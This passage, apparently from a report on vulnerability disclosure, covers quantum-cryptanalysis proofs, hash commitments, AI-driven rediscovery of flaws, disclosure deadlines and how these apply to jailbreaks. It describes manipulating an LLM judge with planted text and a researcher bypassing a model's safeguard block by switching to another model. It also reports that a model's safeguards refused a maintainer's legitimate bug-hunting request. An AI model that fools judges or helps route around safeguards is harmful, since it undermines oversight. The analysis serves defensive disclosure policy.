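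The proof does not cover the full calculation. Symbolic Software's *Recommending Post-Quantum Native Design Under Epistemic Duress* points out that the proof would not catch an error elsewhere in Shor's algorithm, and that Google did not explain how errors build up over 28 additions. Neither gap is very worrying. The rest of the algorithm is standard, and even if each addition were wrong on 1% of inputs, at most roughly 28% of the values would be wrong, so an attacker might just need another run. The estimates of 500,000 physical qubits and nine minutes are less certain because they depend on error rates that engineers have achieved only on much smaller machines.

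The proof also reveals a little about the method, such as that it handles several bits of the key at a time. Babbush and colleagues considered this harmless because recent papers all handle the key this way. They also note that the proof itself relies on elliptic curves, so someone with a large quantum computer could forge it.

Symbolic Software, a cryptography consultancy, objects more to the precedent than to the mathematics, because less trustworthy teams could also ask the public to accept a proof instead of the evidence. Readers can check only the claim that the prover chose, and cannot look for mistakes in the reasoning around it or find improvements. The consultancy still advised clients to design new systems with post-quantum cryptography, newer algorithms intended to resist quantum computers. Waiting could do them far more harm than moving too early. The figures were enough for that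 decision, and the proof made them more credible than Google's word alone would have.

### A forged proof with better figures

Google's proof was only as reliable as the checking program. In April, the security company Trail of Bits published its own proof with better figures than Google's, without having made any advance in quantum computing. In *We beat Google's zero-knowledge proof of quantum cryptanalysis*, the company explains that its researcher Keegan Ryan had looked for a secret input that would make the program miscount.

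Ryan found two faults in the program. It did not check that the circuit file was well formed, so a malformed instruction could carry out a Toffoli gate without adding to the count. It also accepted operations that erased a qubit, which the rules of quantum circuits forbid. The forged proof attested to a circuit with 1,164 qubits and no Toffoli gates, when the circuit really used about six million. Any expert would have doubted a count of zero, but Ryan could have claimed any believable number instead.

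Google repaired the program, and Babbush and colleagues issued a revised paper dated April 15 with a note about the bug. The bug did not affect their scientific claims. They say the circuits are the same, but outsiders cannot confirm this by comparing the old and new hashes, because the program now computes the hash differently. For about two weeks, a dishonest team could have passed the same test, and readers were relying on Google's reputation more than they knew.

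Google made the mistake easy to find by releasing the checking program with thorough instructions. This is a good argument for publishing the test even when the thing tested stays secret. Trail of Bits concludes that zero-knowledge proofs shift trust from scientific experts to programming languages, compilers and proof systems, rather than removing the need for it. The company also says a proof can't replace eventual publication. Defenders often need the technical details, and best practice in software is to release them about 30 days after a patch.

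### Outside researchers rebuild the circuits

Google kept its circuits secret, but about two months later *Optimized Point Addition Circuits for Elliptic Curve Discrete Logarithms* (Schrottenloher, 2026) described circuits with about 1.5% more qubits than Google's and roughly a tenth fewer Toffoli gates. Schrottenloher, a researcher at Inria in France, released the complete design and code. He wrote that he was following the practice of earlier papers, which aimed to be fully reproducible, and declined to discuss Google's arguments for secrecy. Google's appeal to other researchers did not bind him, just as OpenAI's request to one team in the model-stealing case did not bind another.

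Others soon improved on both designs. *ECDSA.Fail* (2026) reports the results of an open challenge to find circuits that use fewer resources for the same task. *Efficient Record-and-Replay Arithmetic for Quantum Elliptic-Curve Point Addition* (Long, Pender and colleagues, 2026) describes further circuits that came out of the challenge.

| Circuit for one point addition | Qubits | Toffoli gates |
|---|---|---|
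| Google, fewest qubits (March) | 1,175 | 2.7 million |
| Google, fewest gates (March) | 1,425 | 2.1 million |
| Trail of Bits, forged (April) | 1,164 | 0 |
| Schrottenloher, fewest qubits (June) | 1,192 | 2.4 million |
| Schrottenloher, fewest gates (June) | 1,446 | 1.9 million |
| *ECDSA.Fail* (September) | 1,162 | 1.68 million |
| Long and colleagues (September) | 1,419 | 1.36 million |

The teams count gates slightly differently, and Long and colleagues say this prevents them from formally claiming to have beaten Google. But the September circuits use over a third fewer gates than the closest Google design, and the difference in counting is unlikely to explain a gap that large.

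Gidney had not expected the secret to last the year. Four months before the proof, his team had published a paper on a different quantum algorithm that explained the key technique, a compact way to multiply. Schrottenloher read the team's earlier papers and worked out the rest. Gidney now thinks that proofs of this kind have negligible benefits and that "we should just publish openly." Even without such hints, he argues, announcing a secret solution attracts people to the problem, and knowing that a solution exists can be most of the help they need. Criminals and governments also learn from the announcement whom to coerce.

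Ivezic (2026), in *Google's Secret Quantum Circuits for Breaking ECC Reproduced and Improved*, agrees and argues that security teams can now plan around figures anyone can check. His consultancy sells help with such planning, but he is right that open circuits are better evidence than a proof about hidden ones.

Gidney's verdict seems right for quantum circuits but may not apply to jailbreaks. Nobody can run these circuits until someone builds a large enough quantum computer, so the secret had to last for years to protect anyone, and two months achieved nothing. Keeping a jailbreak secret for two months could help, because it works immediately and a vendor might block it in that time. Google's measurement was also accurate, so defenders who trusted its figures in March had correct information two months before Schrottenloher confirmed it.

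### December: a warning without a number

The second case concerned cryptography that may be weak even without a quantum computer. In *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses*, Anthropic had already described its Claude models finding both mathematical flaws in cryptographic algorithms and programmers' mistakes in using them. The difference matters for disclosure because a maintainer can patch a mistake in one program, but a mathematical flaw affects every program that uses the algorithm, and no single vendor can repair it.

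On December 2, the US National Security Agency (NSA) told the owners, operators and suppliers of national security systems to "immediately accelerate" their move to post-quantum cryptography. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) quotes the agency as saying that AI companies had told the government about new findings that affect "some cryptographic systems currently in use". The NSA and two other US agencies said in a separate statement that the advances posed no "immediate and widespread threat". Eight technology companies, including Apple, Google, Anthropic and OpenAI, urged organisations to switch as soon as possible.

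Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) confirmed the finding the next day. Its chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, told journalists "that discovery is new, and that discovery is valid", according to *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026). Whitehouse would not name the algorithms or say whether an attack needed a quantum computer. He did not expect criminals to be able to exploit the discovery, and said the public should not worry about their bank accounts.

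The NCSC has expert cryptographers, so its confirmation is useful. But it learned of the discovery from its US partner through classified channels, and Whitehouse did not explain how the agency established that the discovery was valid. It is therefore hard to tell how independent the confirmation was.

In a joint statement on December 5, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said that their researchers had separately found the weaknesses in recent months while testing unreleased models. The companies said they had promptly told the US government and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when. They also said the weaknesses do not affect the US post-quantum standards and are not an immediate threat to the public. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'*, the statement confirmed a *Financial Times* report from two days earlier.

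The companies said they look for such weaknesses to learn what their models can do before release and to give defenders time to act. They pointed out that laboratories outside the United States are also doing this research, and cited the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's argument that slowing legitimate work will not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. They have restricted access to the findings, tightened security around their most capable models, and withheld their methods and the exact dates of discovery. They are also adding safeguards to stop their models from helping others develop new attacks on widely used cryptography.

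The point about other laboratories supports warning people quickly, but it also suggests that the secret may not last long. If two companies made such discoveries separately within months, a third could too. The statement does not specify whether the companies found the same weakness. That information would have been the best public clue to how hard the weakness is to find.

### How outsiders filled the gaps

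With no algorithm named, experts searched the official wording for clues. In *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, the cryptography engineer Filippo Valsorda (2026) concluded that 256-bit elliptic curves were probably broken or much weaker than people had thought. The NSA had asked operators to record where they used certain algorithms, including those curves but not larger ones or RSA. He also inferred that the attack would run on ordinary computers, because the agency mentioned no breakthrough in quantum hardware.

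Ryan Hurst (2026), in *Why the NSA wants you to hurry*, was less confident about what the same list showed. The NSA had already preferred larger curves and RSA in its earlier guidance, so the list might have looked the same without any new attack. Matthew Prince, chief executive of Cloudflare, which had been briefed, advised people on what to assume about "anything that uses RSA or Elliptic Curve cryptography".

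Hurst has the stronger argument about the evidence, though Valsorda may well be right about the curves. Both recommend adopting the post-quantum standards. The December announcements met CERT/CC's basic test that disclosure should prompt action, because a replacement existed and people could adopt it without knowing what was wrong with the old algorithms. When a jailbreak is disclosed, such a replacement seldom exists.

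The missing details matter more to organisations that can't yet switch to post-quantum signatures. Valsorda suggests they use RSA or a larger elliptic curve as a stopgap. If his inference is correct, that is sound advice. If the weakness extends to everything on Prince's list, an organisation that follows it will have done a lot of work to move from one vulnerable algorithm to another. Companies that the government briefed can avoid this mistake, but others have to guess whether the stopgap is safe.

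Urgency is just as hard to judge, because, as Hurst notes, the agencies have disclosed neither the lost security margin nor the resources an attack would need. The best publicly known attack on a 256-bit curve takes about 2^128 steps on an ordinary computer. An attack that took 2^110 steps would be an important research result, but nobody could carry it out, while one that took 2^70 would be within reach of a rich government. Valsorda thought the US wording could mean that an attack was barely practical and affordable to only a few organisations.

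The people who know the details have also set very different deadlines. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to finish moving their systems in the first half of 2027, several years earlier than they previously intended. The NCSC has kept its target of the end of 2030 for the highest-priority systems, though Whitehouse stressed that the target was not optional. The companies' decision is probably the most informative part of their announcement, because it will cost them money. But companies can move their own systems faster than a country can, so the two dates may reflect the same view of the danger.

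Investors had no figure to judge by either. Bitcoin fell about 13% on December 3, to a low of $50,926, according to Inquisitr's *Bitcoin falls 13% to lowest since August 2024 after NSA quantum warning* (2026). An analyst at the investment company CoinShares blamed the fall largely on the NSA's announcement, as did Euronews in the headline *Bitcoin plunges to two-year low after NSA warns AI discoveries threaten cryptography* (2026). In *Bitcoin Crashes as NSA Sparks Fears of Crypto Apocalypse*, Tangermann (2026) complained that technology leaders were vague and sometimes contradicted each other.

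Google had warned that unsupported claims could damage confidence in cryptocurrencies. The fall in price fits that warning, but it doesn't show that publishing figures would have calmed the market. If Valsorda is right, Bitcoin depends on the kind of curve that is at risk, and accurate figures could have made the fall worse.

The companies could have offered stronger evidence without publishing their method. If the attack is practical to run, they could ask an outsider for a newly generated public key and return the matching private key. That would prove the capability and reveal almost nothing about how they did it, though it would reveal which algorithm was weak. If the attack still takes too much computation to run, they could use Google's approach instead, but that took months of work on a problem with a convenient subroutine to test.

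### Hash commitments

Publishing a hash is a much easier way to prove later what someone knew earlier. A hash hides the contents of a file and is, in practice, unique to it. A researcher can publish the hash of a report today and the report itself in a year, and anyone can then recompute the hash to check that the text has not changed. If the report is short or predictable, the researcher should add random characters before hashing it so that people can't discover the text by hashing likely guesses.

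AI companies already use this method for software flaws. Anthropic (2026) keeps a public ledger of hashes for vulnerabilities that Claude models have found in open-source programs. The ledger had 7,349 entries on November 2. At first, an entry contains only a hash and a date. Anthropic adds the severity once it has reported the flaw to the program's maintainers, and reveals the project and the type of bug when the disclosure period ends. Readers can then check the details against the original hash.

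This combines disclosure by measurement with a commitment to each finding. Outsiders can see how many serious flaws remain unrepaired without learning where they are, and Anthropic can't quietly change a finding afterwards. Anthropic also keeps withdrawn entries on the list. Otherwise, a company could commit to many contradictory claims and later reveal only the ones that turned out to be true.

The dates are less reliable than the hashes. Anthropic says they come from its own records and can be earlier than the day it computed or first listed the hash. To prove a date to a sceptic, it would need an outside timestamp or an archived copy of the page. A hash also doesn't show whether the report is correct. Security firms confirmed 94.2% of the findings they reviewed, and the hashes of the others looked no different.

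The joint statement in December included no hash, although adding one would have taken almost no effort. A hash of the companies' technical findings and their assessment of the danger would have revealed neither the method nor the date of discovery. If they ever publish the details, the hash would have let readers check whether "not an immediate threat" fairly described what the companies knew at the time.

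### Which tools would work for a jailbreak

Google's proof depended on a fixed program that anyone could run and a calculation with one right answer. A jailbreak of a hosted model has neither. The finder doesn't have the model's weights, and the vendor may change the model or its classifiers the next day. Only the vendor could produce a proof about what its model does, and a vendor that disputes a report has little reason to produce one. The proof would also require a lot of computation, since Google's covered a run of several billion steps and a large model may need more than that for every word it writes.

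Part of the problem does not arise with open-weight models, because the file does not change. A finder could in principle prove that a secret prompt makes a particular copy produce an answer that a particular judge marks as harmful. But the proof would not show that the judge was right, and MLCommons found that its automated judge made many mistakes on responses that people had labelled.

Ryan forged the proof by writing a secret input that the checking program mishandled, and nobody who saw only the proof could have noticed. Google could repair the two faults, which were in ordinary code. The problem is more serious when the judge is a language model, because cleverly worded text may mislead it and there is no comparable repair. A dishonest finder could write a prompt that produces harmless nonsense along with a message that causes the judge to label it dangerous. Vetted people therefore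 have to read the answer.

Google's way of choosing tests is easier to apply to jailbreaks. Someone who claims a universal jailbreak could pick the requests on which it works. The finder would have less control if the hash of the jailbreak determined which requests a tester drew from a large pool, but with too few tests the finder could still pass by retrying. Suppose that a jailbreak works on half of all requests and has to succeed on 15 out of 20 to count as universal. It would pass by luck about 2% of the time, so a finder who could check the results privately would need only about 50 trivial rewordings, each with a new hash and a new set of requests, to expect a pass. The tester could prevent this by adding its own random number to the selection after the finder has committed to the prompt.

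Hash commitments would work for AI vulnerabilities with almost no change, because they don't depend on the model or the judge. A researcher who reports a jailbreak could publish the hash of the prompt, the transcripts and the model version on the same day. If the vendor later disputed when it learned of the flaw, or claimed it had received something less serious, the researcher could show the file to an arbiter. MLCommons could publish a hash of its secret prompts with each set of scores, so that auditors could check that they had the prompts behind those scores and not a later version.

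A hash could also have shown whether Anthropic had the right report in the dispute over Claude Fable 5. Anthropic had reviewed a report that it only believed to be the basis of the government's order. If the government had included the report's hash in its letter, Anthropic could have checked within seconds. The two sides would still have disagreed about how dangerous the jailbreak was.

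## Whether withheld details stay secret once AI agents can search for them

A hash hides the text of a report, but others can still find the same flaw. Outside researchers rebuilt Google's withheld quantum circuits in about two months. AI agents can now find some ordinary software flaws much faster, especially if they know roughly where to look. Disclosure by measurement protects people only while the withheld part is hard to rediscover, so whoever discloses a flaw needs to know how much the published details would help others find it.

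### A flaw found from a rough idea

In August 2026, Anil Madhavapeddy, a computer scientist at Cambridge, received a private report of a flaw in a web library for the OCaml programming language. Someone had found it with Claude Fable. *Just a rumour of a bug is enough* (Madhavapeddy, 2026) describes what happened when he tried to handle it in the usual way.

Before studying the proposed fix in detail, he asked his own AI agent to look for similar problems in the affected code. Fable's cybersecurity safeguards blocked the request, so he switched to DeepSeek V4 Pro, which found several related flaws. His agent also took less than a minute to write an exploit that worked on a test server.

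He then posted a fix publicly for other developers to review, which normally takes a few days. About ten minutes later, his website started receiving requests meant to exploit the flaw. He released the repaired version on August 22.

The requests reached Madhavapeddy's server after the fix was public, and an attacker can work out a flaw by reading its fix. They are therefore evidence about how fast attackers use a published fix, rather than about hints. Some may also be coincidence, since automated scanners constantly try common attacks on websites and he doesn't say how many such requests arrived before he posted the fix. He does say, however, that the requests matched the exact pattern of the bug.

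His own search is better evidence about hints, but he gave the agent a generous one, because he knew which code to examine and what kind of mistake to look for. Someone who had heard only that an OCaml library was unsafe would have had far more to search. Of the six levels of detail, he had the third, the general class of attack, along with the source code. From these, his agent produced something close to the sixth, a working exploit.

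### What a description adds

Madhavapeddy cites an experiment by Fang and colleagues that measured how much a vulnerability's description helps an agent exploit it. They tested an agent based on GPT-4, now a very old model, on 15 known software vulnerabilities. The agent exploited 13 of them (87%) when given the public CVE descriptions, but only one (7%) without them. That difference is too large to be explained by the small sample.

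The experiment measured what an agent could do, not how often criminals attacked, and the evidence from real attacks is less clear. Madhavapeddy mentions that attackers first tried to exploit a flaw in marimo, a programming tool, nine hours after the public advisory, although nobody had published a proof of concept. For a flaw in Langflow, a tool for building AI applications, the delay was 20 hours.

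These cases don't show that publishing exploit code is harmless. More people might have attacked, or attacked sooner, if they'd had the code, and that difference can't be measured from two incidents without a comparison group.

He also cites Google's *M-Trends* figures for the average time between a patch and the first exploitation, which fell from about 63 days in 2018 and 2019 to below zero in 2024 and is now minus seven days. Since exploitation now starts a week before the patch on average, many attackers can't have learned about the flaw from the patch or anything published with it. But the average leaves out flaws that nobody exploited, and some of those may have stayed safe because the finder kept the details private.

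### Project Zero's early notices

Google's Project Zero, a team that hunts for flaws in widely used software, deliberately publishes a much smaller hint. On July 29, 2025, it began a trial in which it announces each flaw within about a week of reporting it to the vendor. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Google to Publicly Report New Vulnerabilities Within One Week of Vendor Disclosure*, the trial was meant to make flaws more visible and get patches to users sooner.

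The team was most concerned about delays between companies. A chip maker may have fixed a driver while phone makers that use the chip have not yet added the fix to their products. Willis (2025), announcing the trial for Project Zero, pointed out that a flaw is fixed for users only when they install the update. An early notice gives phone makers a reason to ask their supplier what fixes are coming.

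The main safeguard is how little the notice contains. Project Zero's *Reporting Transparency* lists each flaw's reference number, vendor, product, report date and deadline, but not its type or severity. For example, two reports sent to Apple on October 30, 2026 appear only as flaws in "Image Frameworks" with a deadline of January 28, 2027. According to SecurityWeek's *Google Project Zero Tackles Upstream Patch Gap With New Policy*, the trial was not expected to affect the exploitation of new flaws.

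That expectation dates from 2025 and is less reliable now. An attacker with an agent can learn from "Image Frameworks" which part of Apple's software to search, and that experts have recently found something there. It is still a much weaker hint than Madhavapeddy's, because it covers a lot of code and doesn't identify the kind of mistake. Project Zero's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* confirms that the notices will continue, although the team changed its deadlines in November because of AI. The team presumably still believes that a product name reveals little. It could check by comparing attacks on the listed products before and after each notice.

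Anthropic's public ledger of vulnerabilities gives a flaw's severity before it names the project. Publishing both at once would show attackers which projects were most worth searching.

### Finding the same flaw without a hint

In October 2026, PHP, the programming language behind roughly seven in ten websites, needed an emergency release to fix two flaws known as PHP2Shell. They affected every version since 2012 and had a severity score of 9.2 out of 10. The security company Wiz found both. According to Zorz's *AI-found bugs are expected to rise* (2026), another company, Calif, independently found one of them using GPT-5.6 Sol. Tolmo's *We can now find flaws faster than anyone can fix them* reports that three teams independently turned the same defect into a working attack within six weeks.

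Tolmo's writer, Mihail Kirov, had reported two problems in the same part of PHP during an audit in 2024, and the auditors classed one as only a crash. The code had not changed since, and he attributes the later discoveries to its now taking less effort to examine. His company sells AI security tools, but three separate finds are good evidence regardless of who reports them. In *PHP2Shell*, Katie Moussouris (2026) predicts many more disclosures involving several parties as people with AI tools examine the same basic software.

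Keeping a vulnerability report confidential protects much less if attackers can find the flaw themselves. Valsorda (2026) draws that conclusion for open-source software in *Vulnerability Reports Are Not Special Anymore*. He used to tell new members of the Go programming language's security team that they owed researchers a prompt reply because researchers offered rare insight and kept it private. He now thinks neither the insight nor the confidentiality is worth much, because attackers can ask their own model. Attackers also find it as hard as defenders do to tell which of the model's suggestions are real.

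Jeremy Stanley, an open-source developer, had raised a similar idea on a security mailing list in April. He was tempted to assume that anyone could easily rediscover flaws found with a language model, and to stop handling them under embargo. In *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*, Dahlman (2026) replied that the answer depends on how someone found the flaw. A flaw that a small model on a home computer finds by reading the code is very different from one that cost Anthropic tens of thousands of dollars in computing to find.

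Given Dahlman's distinction, the hours or dollars that a finder spent roughly indicate how long a flaw will stay secret, as well as how strong the product is. An embargo of several months makes little sense for a flaw that cost $20 to find, but may be reasonable for one that cost $50,000. The estimate will soon be out of date, because newer models make the same search cheaper.

### Rebuilding a withheld tool

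A finder who publishes a method but not the code relies on the code being hard to recreate. In October 2026, researchers at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, tested this assumption with AI tools for biology. Some developers describe such tools in a paper but withhold the code, for commercial reasons or to prevent misuse. AISI's *Can AI coding agents rebuild biological AI tools from a paper?* (2026) explains that people who can rebuild a tool from public information can bypass its access controls.

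*ReproBAIT* (Muthupandiyan, Dur and colleagues, 2026) tested whether four AI models, two with open weights and two without, could rebuild selected functions of three tools. For each attempt, an agent had 12 hours, one graphics processor, the training data and no internet. It received either the abstract or the full text of the original paper. The researchers ran three attempts for every combination and scored the results as a percentage of the original tool's score on the same measure.

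| Tool | Average score, abstract only | Average score, full paper | Average cost per attempt | Attempts with signs of memorisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed-source, simplest | 100.9% | 99.8% | $12.73 | 3 of 24 |
| Open-source, from 2022 | 84.5% | 92.2% | $19.22 | 17 of 24 |
| Open-source, from 2025, most complex | No clear success | No clear success | $31.24 | 4 of 24 |

The first row is less alarming than it looks. Working from an abstract, all four models matched a tool whose developer had withheld the code, but the score covered only one fairly easy requirement, which left almost no room for agents to outperform each other. Meeting that requirement doesn't show that the agents recreated everything that makes the tool valuable.

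On the second tool, a harder test, Claude Opus 5 averaged 101% of the original score from the abstract and 109.5% from the full paper. The original developers' training code reached 89% when the researchers ran it under the same limits. But this tool's code is public, and in most attempts an automated check found signs that the models had memorized parts of it. They might do worse on a tool whose code was not in their training data.

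On the most complex tool, GPT-5.6 Sol scored about 100%, but by looking up known answers instead of building the tool. No other attempt scored above 60%. The original code also failed completely in 12 hours, so these scores may reflect the time limit more than the agents' abilities, and a determined group could spend longer.

These results suggest that training data may be the more useful thing to control through managed access, at least where outsiders can't easily collect their own. Every agent received the data, so the test cannot show how well they would have done without it, and Muthupandiyan and colleagues recommend more research on restricting data. The Paraphrase Project placed both its data and its code with IBBIS.

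They also bear on AISI's automated attack on safety classifiers, which it published without the attack strings, the code or some details of the algorithm. An agent that understood the algorithm could probably write the code and generate new strings, so most of the protection likely comes from withholding the algorithm's details. A rebuilt attack is also easy to test, since the attacker can see whether the model answers. But attempts on a hosted model cost money and may alert the vendor, whereas the agents in AISI's test could check their work freely.

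### Shorter deadlines and wider coordination

Both Project Zero and Anthropic responded to AI by changing their disclosure deadlines in November 2026.

| Finder | Earlier limit | New limit |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, high and critical severity | 90 days | 30 days, for flaws reported from January 1, 2027 |
| Anthropic, all other flaws | 90 days | 45 days, for flaws reported from January 1, 2027 |
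| Project Zero | 90 days, plus 30 for users to install a fix | 90 days in all; 60 from February 2, 2027; 30 from January 3, 2028 |

Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) gives rediscovery as a main reason for the update. A 90-day limit made sense when a flaw was likely to stay private for months, but Anthropic reports that different finders now discover the same flaws more often. It will go to an outside coordinator after 15 days without a reply, instead of 30. The seven-day limit for flaws under active attack stays the same. Anthropic will negotiate longer periods for critical infrastructure and for fixes that require changing a technical standard.

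Anthropic and Project Zero disagree about whether to withhold technical details after a fix is out. Anthropic will still wait 30 days, down from 45, before publishing them in full. Project Zero has stopped granting extra time. Silvanovich (2026) argues in *Policy and Disclosure* that attackers can now work out a flaw from its patch almost immediately, so continued silence gives users a false sense of secrecy. She calls zero delay a reasonable but imperfect model of what attackers do. Madhavapeddy's ten minutes fit that model. For open-source software, where anyone can read the patch, Project Zero seems to have the better argument. Anthropic's wait may still slow people who can use an explanation but would not bother to analyse a patch.

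PHP2Shell shows how a 30-day deadline could expire before a fix exists. Willison (2026) reproduces Wiz's timeline. Wiz reported the flaws on August 24, PHP acknowledged the reports on September 21, and the fix came out on October 21. A 30-day deadline would have expired on September 23, two days after PHP's reply and four weeks before the fix. A 60-day deadline would have expired two days after the fix. PHP might have moved faster under a shorter deadline, and a finder could have made an exception. Project Zero allows exceptions where delay would prevent harm on a very large scale, but it has granted only five in 12 years.

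Maintainers also have to handle many more reports. The developer of rclone, a file-copying program, received about 20 security reports in the project's first ten years and over 40 in one month of 2026, according to Willison (2026). About three quarters of them identified something that needed attention. Dahlman argues that dropping embargoes would not get such flaws fixed sooner, because it would only force maintainers to keep switching between emergencies. Anthropic tries to reduce this burden by including a patch or another remedy where it can, and by agreeing on a pace before it sends one project a large number of reports.

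OpenAI's answer is to organise the embargo better. In October it proposed a five-stage process, based on the work on PHP, for critical flaws that affect many products. Zorz describes the stages:

1. Maintainers, researchers and technical partners confirm the flaw and build a fix. They also use leading AI models to look for ways around the fix.
2. Organisations that need time to prepare, such as hosting companies, get early access.
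3. Governments join the response.
4. Once the plans are settled, maintainers tell more distributors and operators.
5. After the fix is released, everyone involved publishes guidance and helps users install it.

Recipients get only what their job requires, which ranges from signs of an attack to a working exploit. The maintainers make the final decision about who hears first. This is managed access applied to an ordinary software flaw, and every additional recipient could leak the details. If 50 organisations each had an independent 1% chance of leaking, the chance of at least one leak would be about 39%. In PHP's case, Tolmo reports that details leaked the day before the planned release, which then had to go out early. OpenAI warned that "even limited details can reveal a vulnerability", and asked other organisations how to weigh early notice against that risk.

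Red Hat, which distributes open-source software to businesses, also defends coordination. In *Responsible disclosure in the age of Vulnpocalypse*, Fox (2026) argues that however quickly AI finds flaws and creates exploits, disclosure still needs a process run by people who trust each other. Such a process can have a shorter deadline. Even if some attackers already know of a flaw, a hosting company that blocks it a week early protects its customers from them. Telling defenders early therefore helps even when secrecy is imperfect, but making them wait for details helps only if the details stay secret.

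### What this means for jailbreaks and prompt injection

For an AI flaw, the general class of attack may be the most valuable hint, and a rough calculation shows how much it could cost. Suppose that outsiders would take 200 days on average to find a jailbreak, with the same chance each day. If a hint makes the search *h* times faster, the chance that somebody finds it during an embargo of *d* days is

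1 − e^(−*hd*/200)

With no hint, *h* is 1, so the risk is 36% over 90 days and 14% over 30. If the finder names the class on the first day and this makes the search five times faster, the risk over 30 days rises to 53%. In this example, a 30-day embargo with the hint is riskier than a 90-day embargo without it.

A factor of five is plausible. In FAR.AI's tests on Gemini 3.1 Pro, an expert's combinations of techniques worked about 26 times as often as random ones. A sentence naming the right techniques could give a novice, or a novice's agent, some of that advantage. AISI could measure the effect by adapting its rebuilding test to use a jailbreak that the vendor has already blocked. It could tell some agents only the success rate and others the class of attack too, then compare how long each group takes to rebuild the jailbreak on a copy of the model from before the block.

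Until someone has done this, finders should treat the class of attack as closer to the recipe than to the measurement. An attacker learns much less from hearing that a jailbreak exists, because by December 2025 AISI had found a universal jailbreak in every system it had tested. A developer or clearinghouse could therefore copy Project Zero's notices and list the model, the date of the report and the deadline. It should be more careful about disclosing how many hours the jailbreak took, because a figure of ten minutes suggests that a trick already on the internet works.

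Hosted models are easier to repair in one respect, because the vendor can block an attack for all its users at once, without waiting for phone makers or website owners to install anything. Attackers can't read the new classifier as they can an open-source patch, although they will notice when a prompt stops working. Once the vendor has tested the repair, there is little reason to keep the measurement private.

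This makes Anthropic's practice look inconsistent. It will give volunteer maintainers 30 days to fix a serious flaw before it publishes, while participants in its biology bounty need its consent to reveal even a repaired jailbreak. Anthropic argues that when one person finds a flaw, others are increasingly likely to find it too, and this applies equally to jailbreaks. The company trained a classifier against the Amazon technique less than three weeks after the government's order in June. Biology is more dangerous than most software, and a good repair may take longer, but neither point justifies keeping a success rate secret indefinitely.

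AI products that customers install or adapt themselves have the same update delays as other software. If a design flaw lets hidden instructions make an agent send out files, every customer running the agent may need an update, and attackers could use the public patch to find the flaw. OpenAI's staged process suits this case better than a quick announcement, provided early recipients can limit what the agent is allowed to do while they wait.

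Defenders have the least time when a model's weights have been released. An attacker can run an automated search on a downloaded model indefinitely without the developer noticing, and the developer cannot repair the copies already in use. Carlini's patchability rule is therefore a reason to announce such a flaw early. Withholding the prompt still helps against people who would paste one but would not set an agent to look for one, though there will be fewer of them as agents get cheaper and easier to use.
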